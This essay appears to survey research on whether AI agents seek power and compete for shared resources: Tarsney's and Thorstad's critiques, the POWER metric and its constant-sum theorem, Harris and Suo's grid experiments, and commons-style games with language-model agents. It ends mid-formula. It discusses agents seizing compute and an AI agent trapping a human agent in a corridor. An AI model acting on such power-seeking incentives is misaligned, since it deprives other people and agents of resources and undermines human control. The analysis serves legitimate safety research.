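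Thorstad also argues that language models recognise when one goal conflicts with others. He asked GPT-4o, by now an old model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. But GPT-4o was answering a hypothetical question rather than carrying out a task, and the question itself described the harm. When agent A draws a seventh unit of compute, it might not know what agent B loses.

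Agents can also learn to pursue a resource without reasoning about its use. Thorstad describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys and learned to value collecting keys as well. In surroundings with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful, learned to chop them down as fast as possible. In new surroundings, it destroyed the forest. Thorstad notes that both systems were very simple, and he expects models with broad training to make such mistakes less often. Still, premise 2 was true of both agents for a reason that has little to do with premise 1, since they kept gathering after it had stopped being useful.

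Thorstad also objects to arguments that count possible goals. Suppose someone values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a possible person who would rather rob her, but we learn almost nothing from this about how likely such a person is. Similarly, real agents get their goals from training and instructions, so what would be useful for most conceivable goals may not be useful for theirs.

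For deployed agents, we can avoid this problem by looking at the tasks people actually give them. Managing stock, managing cash, writing software and booking appointments all use money, compute or access to something. Premise 1 then becomes a claim we can check against existing tasks, and no longer depends on how we count possible goals.

### How much the thesis predicts

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis. He treats an agent's power as the range of results it can bring about, including gambles between results. He assumes that the agent maximises its expected payoff and that we know nothing about its goals except that it prefers some results to others.

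Tarsney proves that if such an agent must choose between two positions, and the first offers everything the second does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position also extends the agent's options in a way that offers an improvement whatever the agent's goal is, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would accept some risk to reach it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute come close to extending an agent's options in this way, although he admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

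Most real choices are harder to compare, because the agent gives something up whichever option it chooses. Tarsney proves this with an example that works for three or more outcomes. With four outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other option lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
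|---|---|---|
| Finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Finds one outcome perfect and three worthless | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent that is easy to please has a higher expected payoff if it can rule out one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please has a higher expected payoff if it can favour one good outcome. We therefore need to know which kinds of goals are likely before we can tell which option gives more power in a sense that predicts the agent's choice. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations avoids this problem. Measures such as POWER, which average over many goals, can compare any two situations, but only if we assume how likely each goal is.

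The difficulty arises when acquiring a seventh unit of compute costs money, delays the task or provokes another agent. If everything else is equal, there is no difficulty, because an agent can do anything with seven units that it could do with six. Tarsney's clearest case therefore resembles Benson-Tilsen and Soares's cheap lunch, since in both the agent gives up nothing it has a use for. This makes premise 2 most reliable for free, shared supplies and less reliable when acquiring more has such drawbacks.

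Tarsney expects the thesis to be most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and relatively uninformative about agents in a world with many powerful parties. Nobody in such a world can hope for complete control, and seeking power is risky and closes off other options. Partial competition usually takes place under these conditions. However, his doubt concerns large bids for power with serious downsides, and agents can also harm each other through small acquisitions with few downsides.

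One agent can sometimes gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any toppings another suggests. Each friend can get any pizza, so they all have complete power over the order at once. He thinks that when people want different things and will not defer, one person's power must come at least partly at another's expense. Deference is not enough to avoid competition over a rival resource such as a processor-hour, because one agent's use of it prevents another's.

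### New supply

Premise 3 fails if there is enough for everyone. Frank Tipler made a version of this objection in 2015, claiming that resources are so abundant that powerful AI systems would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that plentiful resources elsewhere give an agent no reason to ignore those close by. It will leave the nearby resources alone only if they are not worth what it would take to get them.

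The reply also applies to two agents that share a pool of compute. Suppose A can rent as many processors as it likes from a commercial provider, while the ten units it shares with B are free. A will use the free units first. B's owner has given it no budget for renting, so the provider's large supply doesn't help B.

The reply is less convincing if A has already rented all the compute it can use. A would then gain nothing from the shared units, and the theorems imply only that some of its optimal plans involve taking them. New supply can therefore end the competition if the agents' needs are limited and each agent can get the new supply at a price it will pay. Bostrom gives a reason to expect those limits to be high, at least for very advanced systems. An agent's uses for resources depend on the available technology, and a sufficiently advanced agent could use more computing power to run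 faster or for longer, and more materials for backups and defences.

Most software agents in 2026 are limited by local supply: time on a suitable processor at a particular hour, memory on the machine they run on, calls to an online service with a usage limit, or money that their owner has approved. Chipmakers can add to the world's stock of processors every month, but A and B still have the same ten processor-hours before tonight's deadline. An owner can relax some of these limits quickly by renting another machine or raising a budget, but building a data centre takes far longer than most agents' tasks.

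Extra capacity can also increase demand. If an owner's compute grows from ten units to twenty, the owner may start two more agents with the same needs as A and B. Each agent is then as short of compute as before, although twice as many tasks get done.

### Buying, taking and going without

Some critics of premise 4 think that trade is a better way to get resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite Mark Waser, who argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal, so intelligent systems must become ethical. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades only as long as it gains more by trading than by taking the resources in some other way. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, makes a similar comparison for conflicts between AI systems and humanity. He proposes that the likelihood of aggression depends mainly on how well an AI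 system expects to do by cooperating compared with fighting, so a system that might lose has less reason to start a conflict.

The same comparison applies between two agents. In the earlier example, some spare compute is worth 2 to its holder and 8 to another agent, which gains 3 if it buys the compute at a price of 5. It could instead try to seize the compute, with a penalty of 10 if it fails. If its chance of success is 90%, its expected gain from trying is 6.2, so it does better by seizing. At 60%, the expected gain is only 0.8, so it does better by buying. The two options are equal at about 72%, and a penalty of 30 would raise that figure to about 87%. Whether premise 4 is true therefore depends largely on how well agents can protect their resources and on what happens to agents that try to seize them and fail.

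If the compute is also worth 8 to its holder, no price will suit both agents. The second agent must then go without the compute or try to seize it, which is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 56%. Trade reduces competition only when the agents value the resource differently. In the ten-unit example, the first six units are worth the same to either agent, so they cannot both gain by moving compute between them. They may still reach a deal if one task can wait until tomorrow, or if their owners value the tasks differently and can pay in money.

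Agents must also be able to rely on each other to keep a bargain. Bostrom notes that an agent might miss good deals because potential partners do not trust it. It could then have a reason to make keeping its promises a terminal goal and to let others verify that it has this goal. If agents can do this, they could enforce agreements without a court.

In many shared pools, however, nobody owns a unit until somebody draws it, so taking one is not theft. Agent A only has to draw first, without overcoming B's defences or risking a penalty, and B has nothing to sell. Premise 4 is then true simply because taking is free. If each agent instead had a right to five units, A would have to buy a sixth from B.

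Competition can persist even where premise 4 is false. If A buys a provider's last available hours at the market price, both A and the provider gain, but B, who took no part in the deal, is less likely to finish its task. Premises 1 to 3 are therefore enough for agents with unrelated goals to hinder each other. Premise 4 affects whether the agent that loses a resource receives something in return, and how much the agents waste on attack and defence.

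Rivals can make taking resources more or less attractive. According to *Rational agents have universal drives*, an agent will prefer to acquire resources early, because it can use them for longer and can keep others from using them. Bostrom, by contrast, writes that agents competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to acquire more, for example because a latecomer finds that its competitors already hold everything within reach. Both claims can be right at different times. A rival gives an agent a reason to hurry while a supply is still open to all, but once the agents have divided it, any further gain has to come from someone who may resist. Apart from timing, the result can depend on the other agent's choice, as in the restrain-or-grab game, where both agents move at once and grabbing benefits an agent only if the other shows restraint.

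## Measuring how one agent's options reduce another's

An agent's loss when another agent takes a resource depends on what the first agent wanted the resource for. Measuring the loss only on its current task can be misleading if that task later changes. Some researchers therefore measure how well an agent could do across many possible goals, and how this changes when another agent acts.

### POWER for a single agent

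Alex Turner and several co-authors developed a measure of this kind, called POWER, in work that includes *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, one of two papers Turner discussed on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021). An agent's POWER in a situation is the average of the best payoffs it could get there under each goal it might have, weighted by the probability of each goal. If r(a) is the payoff of action a under a goal r, POWER is the average over r of the maximum of r(a).

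Suppose agent B will receive a task that needs two, four, six or eight units of compute, each with equal probability, and that fails with less. If A takes four of the ten units, B can complete three of the four possible tasks, so its POWER is 0.75. If A takes six, B's POWER is 0.50, and if A takes all ten, it is zero. Taking the fifth and sixth units lowers B's POWER by 0.25, but this is an average across tasks. B can no longer complete the task that needs six units, while its ability to complete the other three is unchanged.

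The result depends on how the task sizes are weighted. If nine tasks in ten need only two units and the other three sizes split the rest equally, losing the same two units lowers B's POWER by about 0.03. POWER also differs from success, because an agent that spends its last credits on finishing its task has achieved its goal but has no credits left for any other.

For agents that act over many steps, the payoff is a stream of rewards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count: each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. At γ = 0.1 an agent cares about little beyond its next step, while at γ = 0.99 a reward 69 steps away still has half its weight. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, a series of posts reporting experiments, build on this definition of an agent's POWER in state s:

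POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over reward functions R of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can expect from s onwards. Subtracting R(s), the reward for the current state, excludes what the agent receives just for starting there. The factor in front turns the remaining total into a weighted average reward per step, so POWER lies between 0 and 1 if rewards do.

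In the experiments, an agent on a grid moves one cell at a time or stays where it is. With one agent, each cell has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that looks only one step ahead takes the best reward within reach, which averages n/(n+1) when it can choose among n cells. Its POWER is therefore about 0.67 at a dead end (stay or leave), 0.75 in a corridor and 0.80 at a junction of three corridors. A far-sighted agent has the most POWER near the centre of the whole maze, where no reward is far away. High POWER thus concentrates in fewer cells as foresight grows, which could lead several far-sighted agents to compete for those cells.

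### POWER when other agents are present

When there are several agents, how well one can do depends on what the others do. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Jacob Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) defines a player's POWER with the other players' strategies held fixed, whatever they are. For each goal the player might have, we find its best reply to those strategies, and then average the payoffs of these replies. Turner had first thought of defining POWER as what a player could achieve against everyone else's best efforts to stop it, but this did not seem quite right to him.

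In the restrain-or-grab game, B's loss when A grabs depends on B's move. POWER removes this dependence by using B's best reply to each of A's moves. B's best reply is to grab if A holds back, which gives B a chance of 1.00, and to hold back if A grabs, which gives B a chance of 0.67. A's grab therefore reduces B's POWER by 0.33.

A player's strategy affects other players' POWER but not its own. So A's grab lowers B's POWER without raising A's, even though grabbing raises A's payoff when B holds back.

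### The constant-sum theorem

Stavrianos proved a result about games in which the payoffs always add up to the same constant, c. Each player's goal is drawn at the start from probabilities that everyone knows, and the payoffs add up to c for every combination of goals and moves. Under any set of strategies, the players' POWER then adds up to at least c, and it adds up to exactly c if and only if the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The proof takes four steps:

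1. For every goal a player might have, its best reply to the others pays at least as much as the strategy it is following. Its POWER is therefore at least as large as its expected payoff.
2. Adding this up over the players, total POWER is at least as large as the total expected payoff.
3. The payoffs add up to c in every outcome, so the total expected payoff is c.
4. Total POWER equals c only if nobody could gain by changing its own strategy, which is what defines a Nash equilibrium.

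Matching pennies is an easy check. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match, and the second wins 1 from the first if they differ, so c, the sum of their payoffs, is zero. If both always show heads, the first player already wins, so its POWER is 1. The second loses but could win by switching to tails, so its POWER is also 1, and the total is 2. If both show heads half the time, neither can gain by changing strategy, and the total is zero. If both show heads three-quarters of the time, each has a POWER of 0.5, for a total of 1. Stavrianos and Turner give the example of chess between two beginners, either of whom could win by playing well enough.

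In a comment on the post, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that total POWER rises as everyone plays worse, which comes close to saying that bad play makes everyone better off. That cannot be true in a zero-sum game. He suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner replied that this would force a sum to stay constant when it really varies, and that the extra POWER reflects a real opportunity to exploit players who make mistakes. In matching pennies with both players on heads, the extra 2 is what the second player could gain by switching. They disagree mostly about the word "POWER", which here measures what each player could get if only that player changed its strategy. These possibilities need not be compatible.

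Another commenter, Adam Shimi, found it obvious that better play in a constant-sum game leaves less for the others. Turner had not found the theorem obvious, and at first expected the sum to be constant under every set of strategies.

Stavrianos and Turner connect the theorem to the conjecture stated in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." A goal is unaligned here if a sufficiently far-sighted agent could pursue it optimally without doing what we want. The conjecture allows for exceptions. An agent whose only optimal policy is to do nothing may be useless but harmless, and an agent that values harming people for its own sake needs no power-seeking incentive to cause a catastrophe.

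The conjecture is based on the intuition that agents start to fight over resources once they are sufficiently advanced. According to Stavrianos and Turner, the theorem matches this intuition because total POWER falls towards c as the players learn to take their opportunities. But it falls because there are fewer mistakes to exploit, not because resources run short. In matching pennies, for example, the total drops from 2 to 0 although the game has no resources that could run out. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad separately challenges what can be inferred from results about single agents.

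The theorem is also of little use for describing how one player gains POWER from another within a single game. In a two-player constant-sum game, each player has the same expected payoff in every equilibrium, and so the same POWER. We have to compare two games to see a transfer, such as those that start before and after A has acquired something. If both games have the same constant and the players reach an equilibrium in each, B loses as much POWER as A gains.

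### Partial competition and the theorem

Only the third step of the proof requires the game to be constant-sum. In every game, total POWER is at least the total expected payoff, and the two are equal if and only if the agents are at an equilibrium. But under partial competition the total payoff varies, so this lower bound on total POWER varies too. The table gives the values for the restrain-or-grab game.

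| A's move / B's move | A's POWER | B's POWER | Total POWER | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain / restrain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| Grab / restrain | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Restrain / grab | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Grab / grab | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

The second and third rows are equilibria. In the mixed equilibrium, where each agent grabs half the time, both have a POWER of 0.75 and the total is 1.50. Total POWER is lowest when both grab, which is not an equilibrium. If one agent corrects its mistake by holding back, total POWER rises from 1.33 to 1.67. In a constant-sum game, by contrast, moving from any other set of strategies to an equilibrium can only lower the total.

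When a commenter asked whether gaining POWER comes at others' expense outside constant-sum games, Stavrianos answered that this was a conjecture. He and Turner also suspected that if all players have identical payoffs, their total POWER is as high as it can be. Identical payoffs alone don't guarantee this. Suppose two agents each get 2 if both use server X, 1 if both use server Y, and nothing if they use different servers. If both are on Y, neither can gain by moving alone, so each has a POWER of 1, although each would have 2 if the other were on X.

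A follow-up from the same project, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, tried to connect the scarcity of POWER to how far players' interests agree. It compares three totals: what the players actually get, the most they could get together, and what they would get if each could have its own favourite outcome. Each total is at least as large as the one before. In the restrain-or-grab game, the players get 1.00 if both grab, could get at most 1.67 together, and would get 2.00 if each had its favourite outcome. The first gap, 0.67, comes from poor coordination, and the second, 0.33, comes from conflicting interests. Sourbut and colleagues later used the second gap for delegation games, but averaged it over the agents instead of adding it.

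This measure does not reliably distinguish between games. With the payoffs chosen in the post, matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma both have a second gap of 2, even though only the first is pure conflict. An implausible but hugely valuable outcome, such as a lottery win, can also change the gap drastically. The post leaves open how any of this relates to POWER.

POWER also does not measure the advantage of being able to change the other players' strategies, because it holds those strategies fixed. Turner gives the example of a driver in a game of Chicken who tears off the steering wheel, so that the other driver has to swerve. Similarly, if A can commit to grabbing before B chooses, B does best to hold back and A gets 1.00. Turner called this an intriguing problem but left it out of the theory, which was meant to describe competition over resources.

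### Two agents on a small grid

Harris and Suo measured the POWER of two agents whose goals can range from identical to unrelated. They call the agents H, for a human, and A, for a powerful AI system. (This A is not the A of the compute example.) H first learns the best policy for each of many randomly drawn reward functions, while A moves at random and is in effect part of the environment. The experimenters then freeze H's policies and let A learn the best reply to each of them, for A's own randomly drawn reward functions. Finally, they calculate how much reward each agent can expect from every starting position, averaged over all pairs of reward functions.

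The order of learning reflects an assumption that a powerful AI system would learn so much faster than a person that the person would seem to stand still. It also avoids requiring both agents to be in equilibrium with each other, which could give POWER several values, as it does in the restrain-or-grab game.

The first grid is three cells by three, and the agents can share a cell, so there are 81 joint positions. When the agents always have identical rewards, their POWER is identical in every position, so the correlation between H's POWER and A's is 1. H then benefits more from A's freedom of movement than from its own. H's POWER is 0.921 when A is in the centre and H is in a corner, but 0.914 when they swap places, because A can make better use of the central position on behalf of both.

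When the agents' rewards are unrelated, H has the most POWER when it is in the centre and A is in a corner. A also has the most POWER when it is in the centre, but its POWER hardly depends on where H is. Across the 81 positions, the correlation between the two agents' POWER is about −0.5. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default" because positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other, even though their final goals are unrelated.

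They then varied how similar the rewards were. The two agents received identical rewards with a probability equal to the correlation between their rewards, and independent rewards otherwise. The correlation between the agents' POWER rose with the reward correlation and reached zero when the reward correlation was about 0.2. On this grid, A's goals had to be somewhat similar to H's before the agents stopped disagreeing, on average, about which positions were good.

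The figure of 0.2 depends heavily on this way of mixing rewards, as the researchers acknowledge. Under their scheme, an agent's POWER in each position is a weighted average of its POWER there in the two extreme cases. Another scheme could produce the same correlation between rewards with a different pattern of agreement. For instance, A's highest rewards might coincide with H's lowest while the overall correlation stayed high, and A would then head for the positions that are worst for H.

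### Blocking a corridor

The later experiments use a 31-cell maze and always give the agents unrelated rewards. In some runs the agents can share a cell and pass through each other, which allows 961 joint positions. In others they cannot, which makes each cell a rival resource and leaves 930 joint positions. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWER.

| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
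|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Forbidding the agents to share a cell reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents and increased it between far-sighted ones. Conflict fell between short-sighted agents because, under this rule, standing side by side takes a move away from each. In one example, H stays in the same cell while A is either next to it in a corridor or further away at a junction, where A has more options. When the agents could share a cell, H's POWER was 0.680 with A in the corridor and 0.653 with A at the junction. When they could not, it was 0.640 with A in the corridor and 0.651 with A at the junction. Both agents then had less POWER when they were adjacent, which gave them a common interest in keeping apart.

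Far-sighted agents have more to gain and lose from an obstacle. The maze has a dead-end corridor at the upper right, and if A stands at its entrance, H cannot get out. H's POWER is much lower when H is in one of the two cells where A could trap it. A's POWER is highest when H is in one of those cells and A is two steps from the blocking position. Standing in the way would limit A's own movements, so A benefits largely from having the option to block. This is interference competition, because A deprives H of the rest of the maze without using that space itself.

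Harris and Suo were surprised by how suddenly the effect appeared as they raised the discount factor. Being able to block the corridor did not visibly increase A's POWER until the discount factor was somewhere above 0.9. A test of such agents with short horizons could therefore miss the behaviour.

### What produces the negative correlations

On the small grid, Harris and Suo draw a separate random reward for each joint position, so a cell's value to H changes completely whenever A moves, and vice versa. They point out that the agents affect each other in this way even when they can share a cell. But this effect may be enough to produce the negative correlation without any competition for positions.

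In a simple case, both agents look one step ahead and H can choose between two cells. If A cannot move, H compares two random rewards and takes the higher, which averages 0.67. If A can also choose between two cells, each of H's cells has two possible rewards, depending on where A goes. H learned its policy while A moved at random, so it picks the cell with the higher average. A goes wherever its own reward is higher. Because A's rewards are unrelated to H's, H does no better than if A moved at random. H's expected reward falls to 0.62, while A's rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

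Giving A more options has therefore raised A's POWER and lowered H's, even though A took nothing from H and did not block its way. H's POWER fell because its surroundings became harder to predict, and it would have fallen just as much if A had chosen its moves by flipping a coin.

The same reasoning gives values close to the maze results for short-sighted agents. If H can choose among four cells and looks only one step ahead, its expected reward is about 0.67 when A has three options and 0.65 when A has four. The experiment, in which the agents had slightly more foresight, gave 0.680 and 0.653. The reasoning also explains why A's POWER hardly depends on H's position. A knows H's move in advance and has the same number of random rewards to choose from wherever H is.

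One could test this by making each agent's reward depend only on its own cell. If the agents could still share cells, neither one's POWER would depend on the other's position, and the correlation across all 81 joint positions would be exactly zero. The −0.5 therefore requires rewards that depend on both agents' positions, as well as unrelated goals. The threshold of 0.2 has the same weakness, since it measures how much similarity is needed to cancel that effect. Harris and his colleagues at Gladstone AI have released their code as POWERplay, which should make this test fairly easy to run.

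Some real situations resemble the original rule. When two programs edit the same files, each edit can change the value of the other program's next step. This unpredictability is a real problem. In a competition for a limited supply, adding more of the resource might remove the problem, but here adding more files or processors would not.

Comparing runs with and without the ban on sharing a cell provides better evidence about rivalry, because both use the same kind of rewards. Being trapped in a corridor harms H under almost any reward rule, but A's incentive to trap H depends more on the rule. In these experiments, A can benefit from keeping H in place because A's rewards depend on where H is. If they depended only on which cell A is in, A would gain little from trapping H beyond keeping it out of the way.

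It also matters that H cannot adapt. H learned its policies before A began to optimise, and cannot learn to stay out of the dead end. An agent that could respond might avoid the corridor or retaliate. Harris and Suo intend their model for cases where one side is far superior. It shows little about two agents of similar ability, which are more common in a shared job queue. They also found in early tests that A's behaviour during H's training made a considerable difference. H was mostly less robust against A later if A had followed a fixed pattern during that training instead of moving at random.

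Harris and Suo describe their conclusions as resting on anecdotal examples, and they could present only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. The examples show that agents with unrelated goals can value positions in opposite ways, and that a far-sighted agent can benefit from being able to confine another, but we can't infer from them how often either happens.

The agents on the grid also differ from trained AI systems. They follow the calculated best policy for a reward function, so the reward is their goal. In a note added to a later copy of Stavrianos's post, Turner calls it a misconception that reward functions specify an AI system's goals, because reward in training mainly determines how the system's internal workings change. An average over possible reward functions is therefore not an average over the goals that trained systems are likely to have.

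### Identical goals and poor information

A reader of the experiments asked whether agents with exactly the same goal could also fight over resources. Suppose two agents want to build the same house, but neither can tell what is going on inside the other. Each might reason that it can't trust anyone else to build the house correctly if it is destroyed. Both might then gather resources to build defences, and eventually fight.

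The experiments cannot resolve this question because A has complete information about H's policy, while H learns without considering that A exists as an agent. This setup also explains why identical rewards led to perfect agreement on the small grid. H did well to leave the central position to A because A had the same rewards and knew how to obtain them.

The agents' beliefs can explain this worry. Suppose each agent is 90% sure that it would build the house correctly, but only 60% sure that the other would. Each then expects that taking the other's materials would raise the chance of a correct house by 30 percentage points. An observer who knew that both agents were equally competent would expect no gain from the transfer, and a loss if they spent materials on defences. Both agents want the house finished, but they disagree about how to get it built. Better information, such as access to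 each other's plans, could end this conflict, but it would not end one between agents that want the last four units of compute for different tasks.

### Later measures

*Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, an informal post that grew out of the work on POWER, proposes a companion measure, IMPACT, of how much a player affects some numerical outcome. A player's IMPACT and POWER can differ widely. For example, an agent that can crash a shared server has a large effect on everyone's results, even if crashing it would never improve its own. The post describes its results as unreviewed.

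In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis argue that even when agents share a task, training them only to maximise the task reward can concentrate power so much that one agent's failure or bad intent would ruin the results for all. They propose explicitly limiting this concentration during training.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) goes further by making other parties' power the agent's objective. It defines a measure of people's long-term power and gives two ways to compute it from a model of the world: exactly, by working back from the last step to the first, or approximately, by having several agents learn together. The agent then favours actions that increase an aggregate of this measure across people, but does not always choose the highest-scoring one. The paper cautiously suggests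 that this might be safer than giving an agent a direct goal of its own. An agent with this objective would score an action lower for taking options from people, whereas A on the grid is indifferent to what H loses. The choice of aggregate matters when the supply is limited, because an action that gives one person more options may leave another with fewer.

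## When agents together demand more than the supply

An agent that takes a unit of a shared resource gets the whole value of that unit. If using it also makes other units less valuable, much of that loss falls on the other agents. Agents that consider only their own payoffs therefore tend to take more in total than is best for the group, even if each can use everything it takes.

### Why self-interested agents take too much

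Suppose several agents run jobs on a server that slows down as its load rises, so that each unit of use is worth 12 minus the total number of units in use. Each unit is worth 10 when the agents use 2 units in total, and nothing when they use 12. An agent that takes x units while the others take y in total gets a payoff of x(12 − x − y).

If the agent takes slightly more, each extra unit is worth 12 − x − y but lowers the value of the x units it already has by 1 each. It stops where the gain equals the loss, 12 − x − y = x, which gives x = (12 − y)/2. If n agents all do this and take equal amounts, the others' total is y = (n − 1)x, so x = 12/(n + 1). This is a Nash equilibrium because no agent can gain by changing only its own use.

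| Agents | Each takes | Total use | Value of a unit | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 |

A single user would reach the best possible total, 36. Two agents could also reach it by taking 3 units each, and each would then get 18 instead of 16. But if one agent takes 3, the other does best by taking 4.5, which gives it 20.25 and leaves the first with 13.50. Each agent considers only the loss on its own units. As the number of agents grows, each ignores a larger part of the loss, and the total payoff approaches zero.

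The same calculation applies to a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to sell and the price falls as total sales rise. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies language-model agents in this game and in one where agents bid for shares of a fixed capacity.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, trace the economic core of this theory to Gordon's 1954 model, in which competition for an open fishery destroys the surplus that coordinated fishing would preserve. Hardin's 1968 article made the problem famous as the tragedy of the commons. Ostrom and her colleagues later showed that communities can avoid it, for example by monitoring use and penalising repeated overuse more heavily.

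### Seven small models and a hard limit

Some systems fail abruptly when demand passes a limit. In Johnson's experiment with seven small language models, each agent decided in every round whether to try for one unit of a resource with a capacity of one to six units. If attempts stayed within capacity, the agents that tried scored +1 and those that held back scored −1. If attempts exceeded capacity, the scores reversed.

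The models did not reason about this choice in words. Each received a string of digits, the number of attempts in recent rounds, and produced probabilities for the next digit. Code outside the model then added up the probabilities of all digits up to the capacity, which gave a forecast f of the chance that there would be room. A second number, the agent's disposition p, determined whether it followed the forecast or did the opposite:

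probability of trying = p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

When the forecast is 0.1, an agent with p = 1 tries 10% of the time, one with p = 0.5 tries 50% of the time, and one with p = 0 tries 90% of the time.

Johnson compared five versions of the population. In the simplest, every agent tried for the resource with probability C/7, where C is the capacity. In the second, agents had identical models and dispositions that adapted to their scores. In the third, agents had different models and always followed their forecasts. The fourth combined different models with adapting dispositions, and the fifth added a rule that sorted agents into groups with similar dispositions. The last three versions each ran for 500 rounds from 20 random starting points at every capacity.

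Diversity and learning together raised overload above the coin-flip level when capacity was below about half the population, and lowered it when capacity was higher. The grouping rule had the opposite effect. In a larger test with fifteen agents, it reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the population and increased it by 8.9 points at 67%. Johnson attributes this to the seven agents typically splitting into two opposed groups of three and one agent on its own. The split limits how many act together, which helps when capacity is low, but the groups are too small to use a high capacity fully.

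At capacity 1, demand exceeded the limit in 91.5% of rounds in the fifth version, while the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of their rounds. An agent wins an overloaded round by holding back, so it gets none of the resource. Because only 8.5% of rounds were not overloaded, about nine-tenths of these agents' wins must have come from staying away. Their win rate shows that they predicted the crowd well, even though almost no agent got a usable unit.

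### Intelligence or average demand?

Johnson concludes that greater sophistication makes a population worse when the resource is scarce. To assess this, it helps to work out how often the coin-flip baseline overloads the system. At capacity 2, each agent tries with probability 2/7, and there is no overload if zero, one or two agents try:

- Nobody tries: (5/7)⁷ = 0.095
- One agent tries: 7 × (2/7) × (5/7)⁶ = 0.266
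- Two agents try: 21 × (2/7)² × (5/7)⁵ = 0.319

These add up to 0.679, so the baseline overloads the system in about 32% of rounds. Its performance depends on setting the coin's weight according to the capacity. The table compares the baseline with seven agents that flip fair coins regardless of the capacity.

| Capacity | Overload with coins weighted C/7 | Overload with fair coins |
|---|---|---|
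| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coins reproduce the main pattern of Johnson's results. They do very badly at capacity 1, almost never overload the system at high capacities, and overtake the baseline between capacities 3 and 4, which is about half the population.

The more elaborate populations might behave like fair coins because Johnson started the seven dispositions evenly spaced between 0 and 1, so their average was one half. If all the models make the same forecast, the average probability of trying is also one half, whatever the forecast is, which gives an average of 3.5 attempts per round at every capacity. In practice the models' forecasts differ and learning can shift the dispositions, but Johnson reports that average demand in the fifth version stayed around three to four even when capacity was higher.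 Random starting dispositions, which Johnson also tried, would not remove the effect if they too averaged about one half.

The experiment therefore mostly compares agents whose average demand matches the capacity with agents whose average demand is about half the population. No version uses more capable models than another. The learning rule in the fourth version makes small random changes to the disposition number and leaves the model unchanged, and the grouping rule is also external code. Johnson recommends that seven electric cars sharing two charging points all run the same cheap software. That advice works only if the software has both numbers, or if somebody who knows them sets the probability in advance.

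### Larger models in a similar game

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested commercial language models that made the decision themselves and knew both the capacity and the number of agents. They ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents and one or two units of capacity. With four agents and two units, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for the smaller ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku). Agents that decided by flipping fair coins, which would make average demand equal to capacity, would overload it in 31.25% of rounds.

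This comparison between larger and smaller models is more relevant to intelligence than the experiment with seven small models, but Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in other ways, including how they added randomness and which personality they gave each agent. Personality had a large effect. In runs with three agents, all using larger models, and one unit of capacity, demand exceeded capacity in 25% of rounds when the instructions described every agent as cautious and in 89% when they described every agent as optimistic. This 64-point difference is more than three times the difference between larger and smaller models.

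The scoring rule also encourages overload. With four agents and two units, trying wins if at most one other agent tries, but staying out wins only if all three others try. When exactly two others try, the agent loses either way. If the agents all choose at random with the same probability, the only equilibrium is for each to try about 65% of the time, which overloads the system in 57% of rounds. The smaller models came close to this, overloading it in 53.8% of rounds. In better equilibria, the same two agents always try and the other two stay out, but the agents had no way to settle who should do which.

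Mori and Johnson suggest that overload occurs because similar models reason alike and so act together. If N agents each try with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ, the variance of total demand is

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

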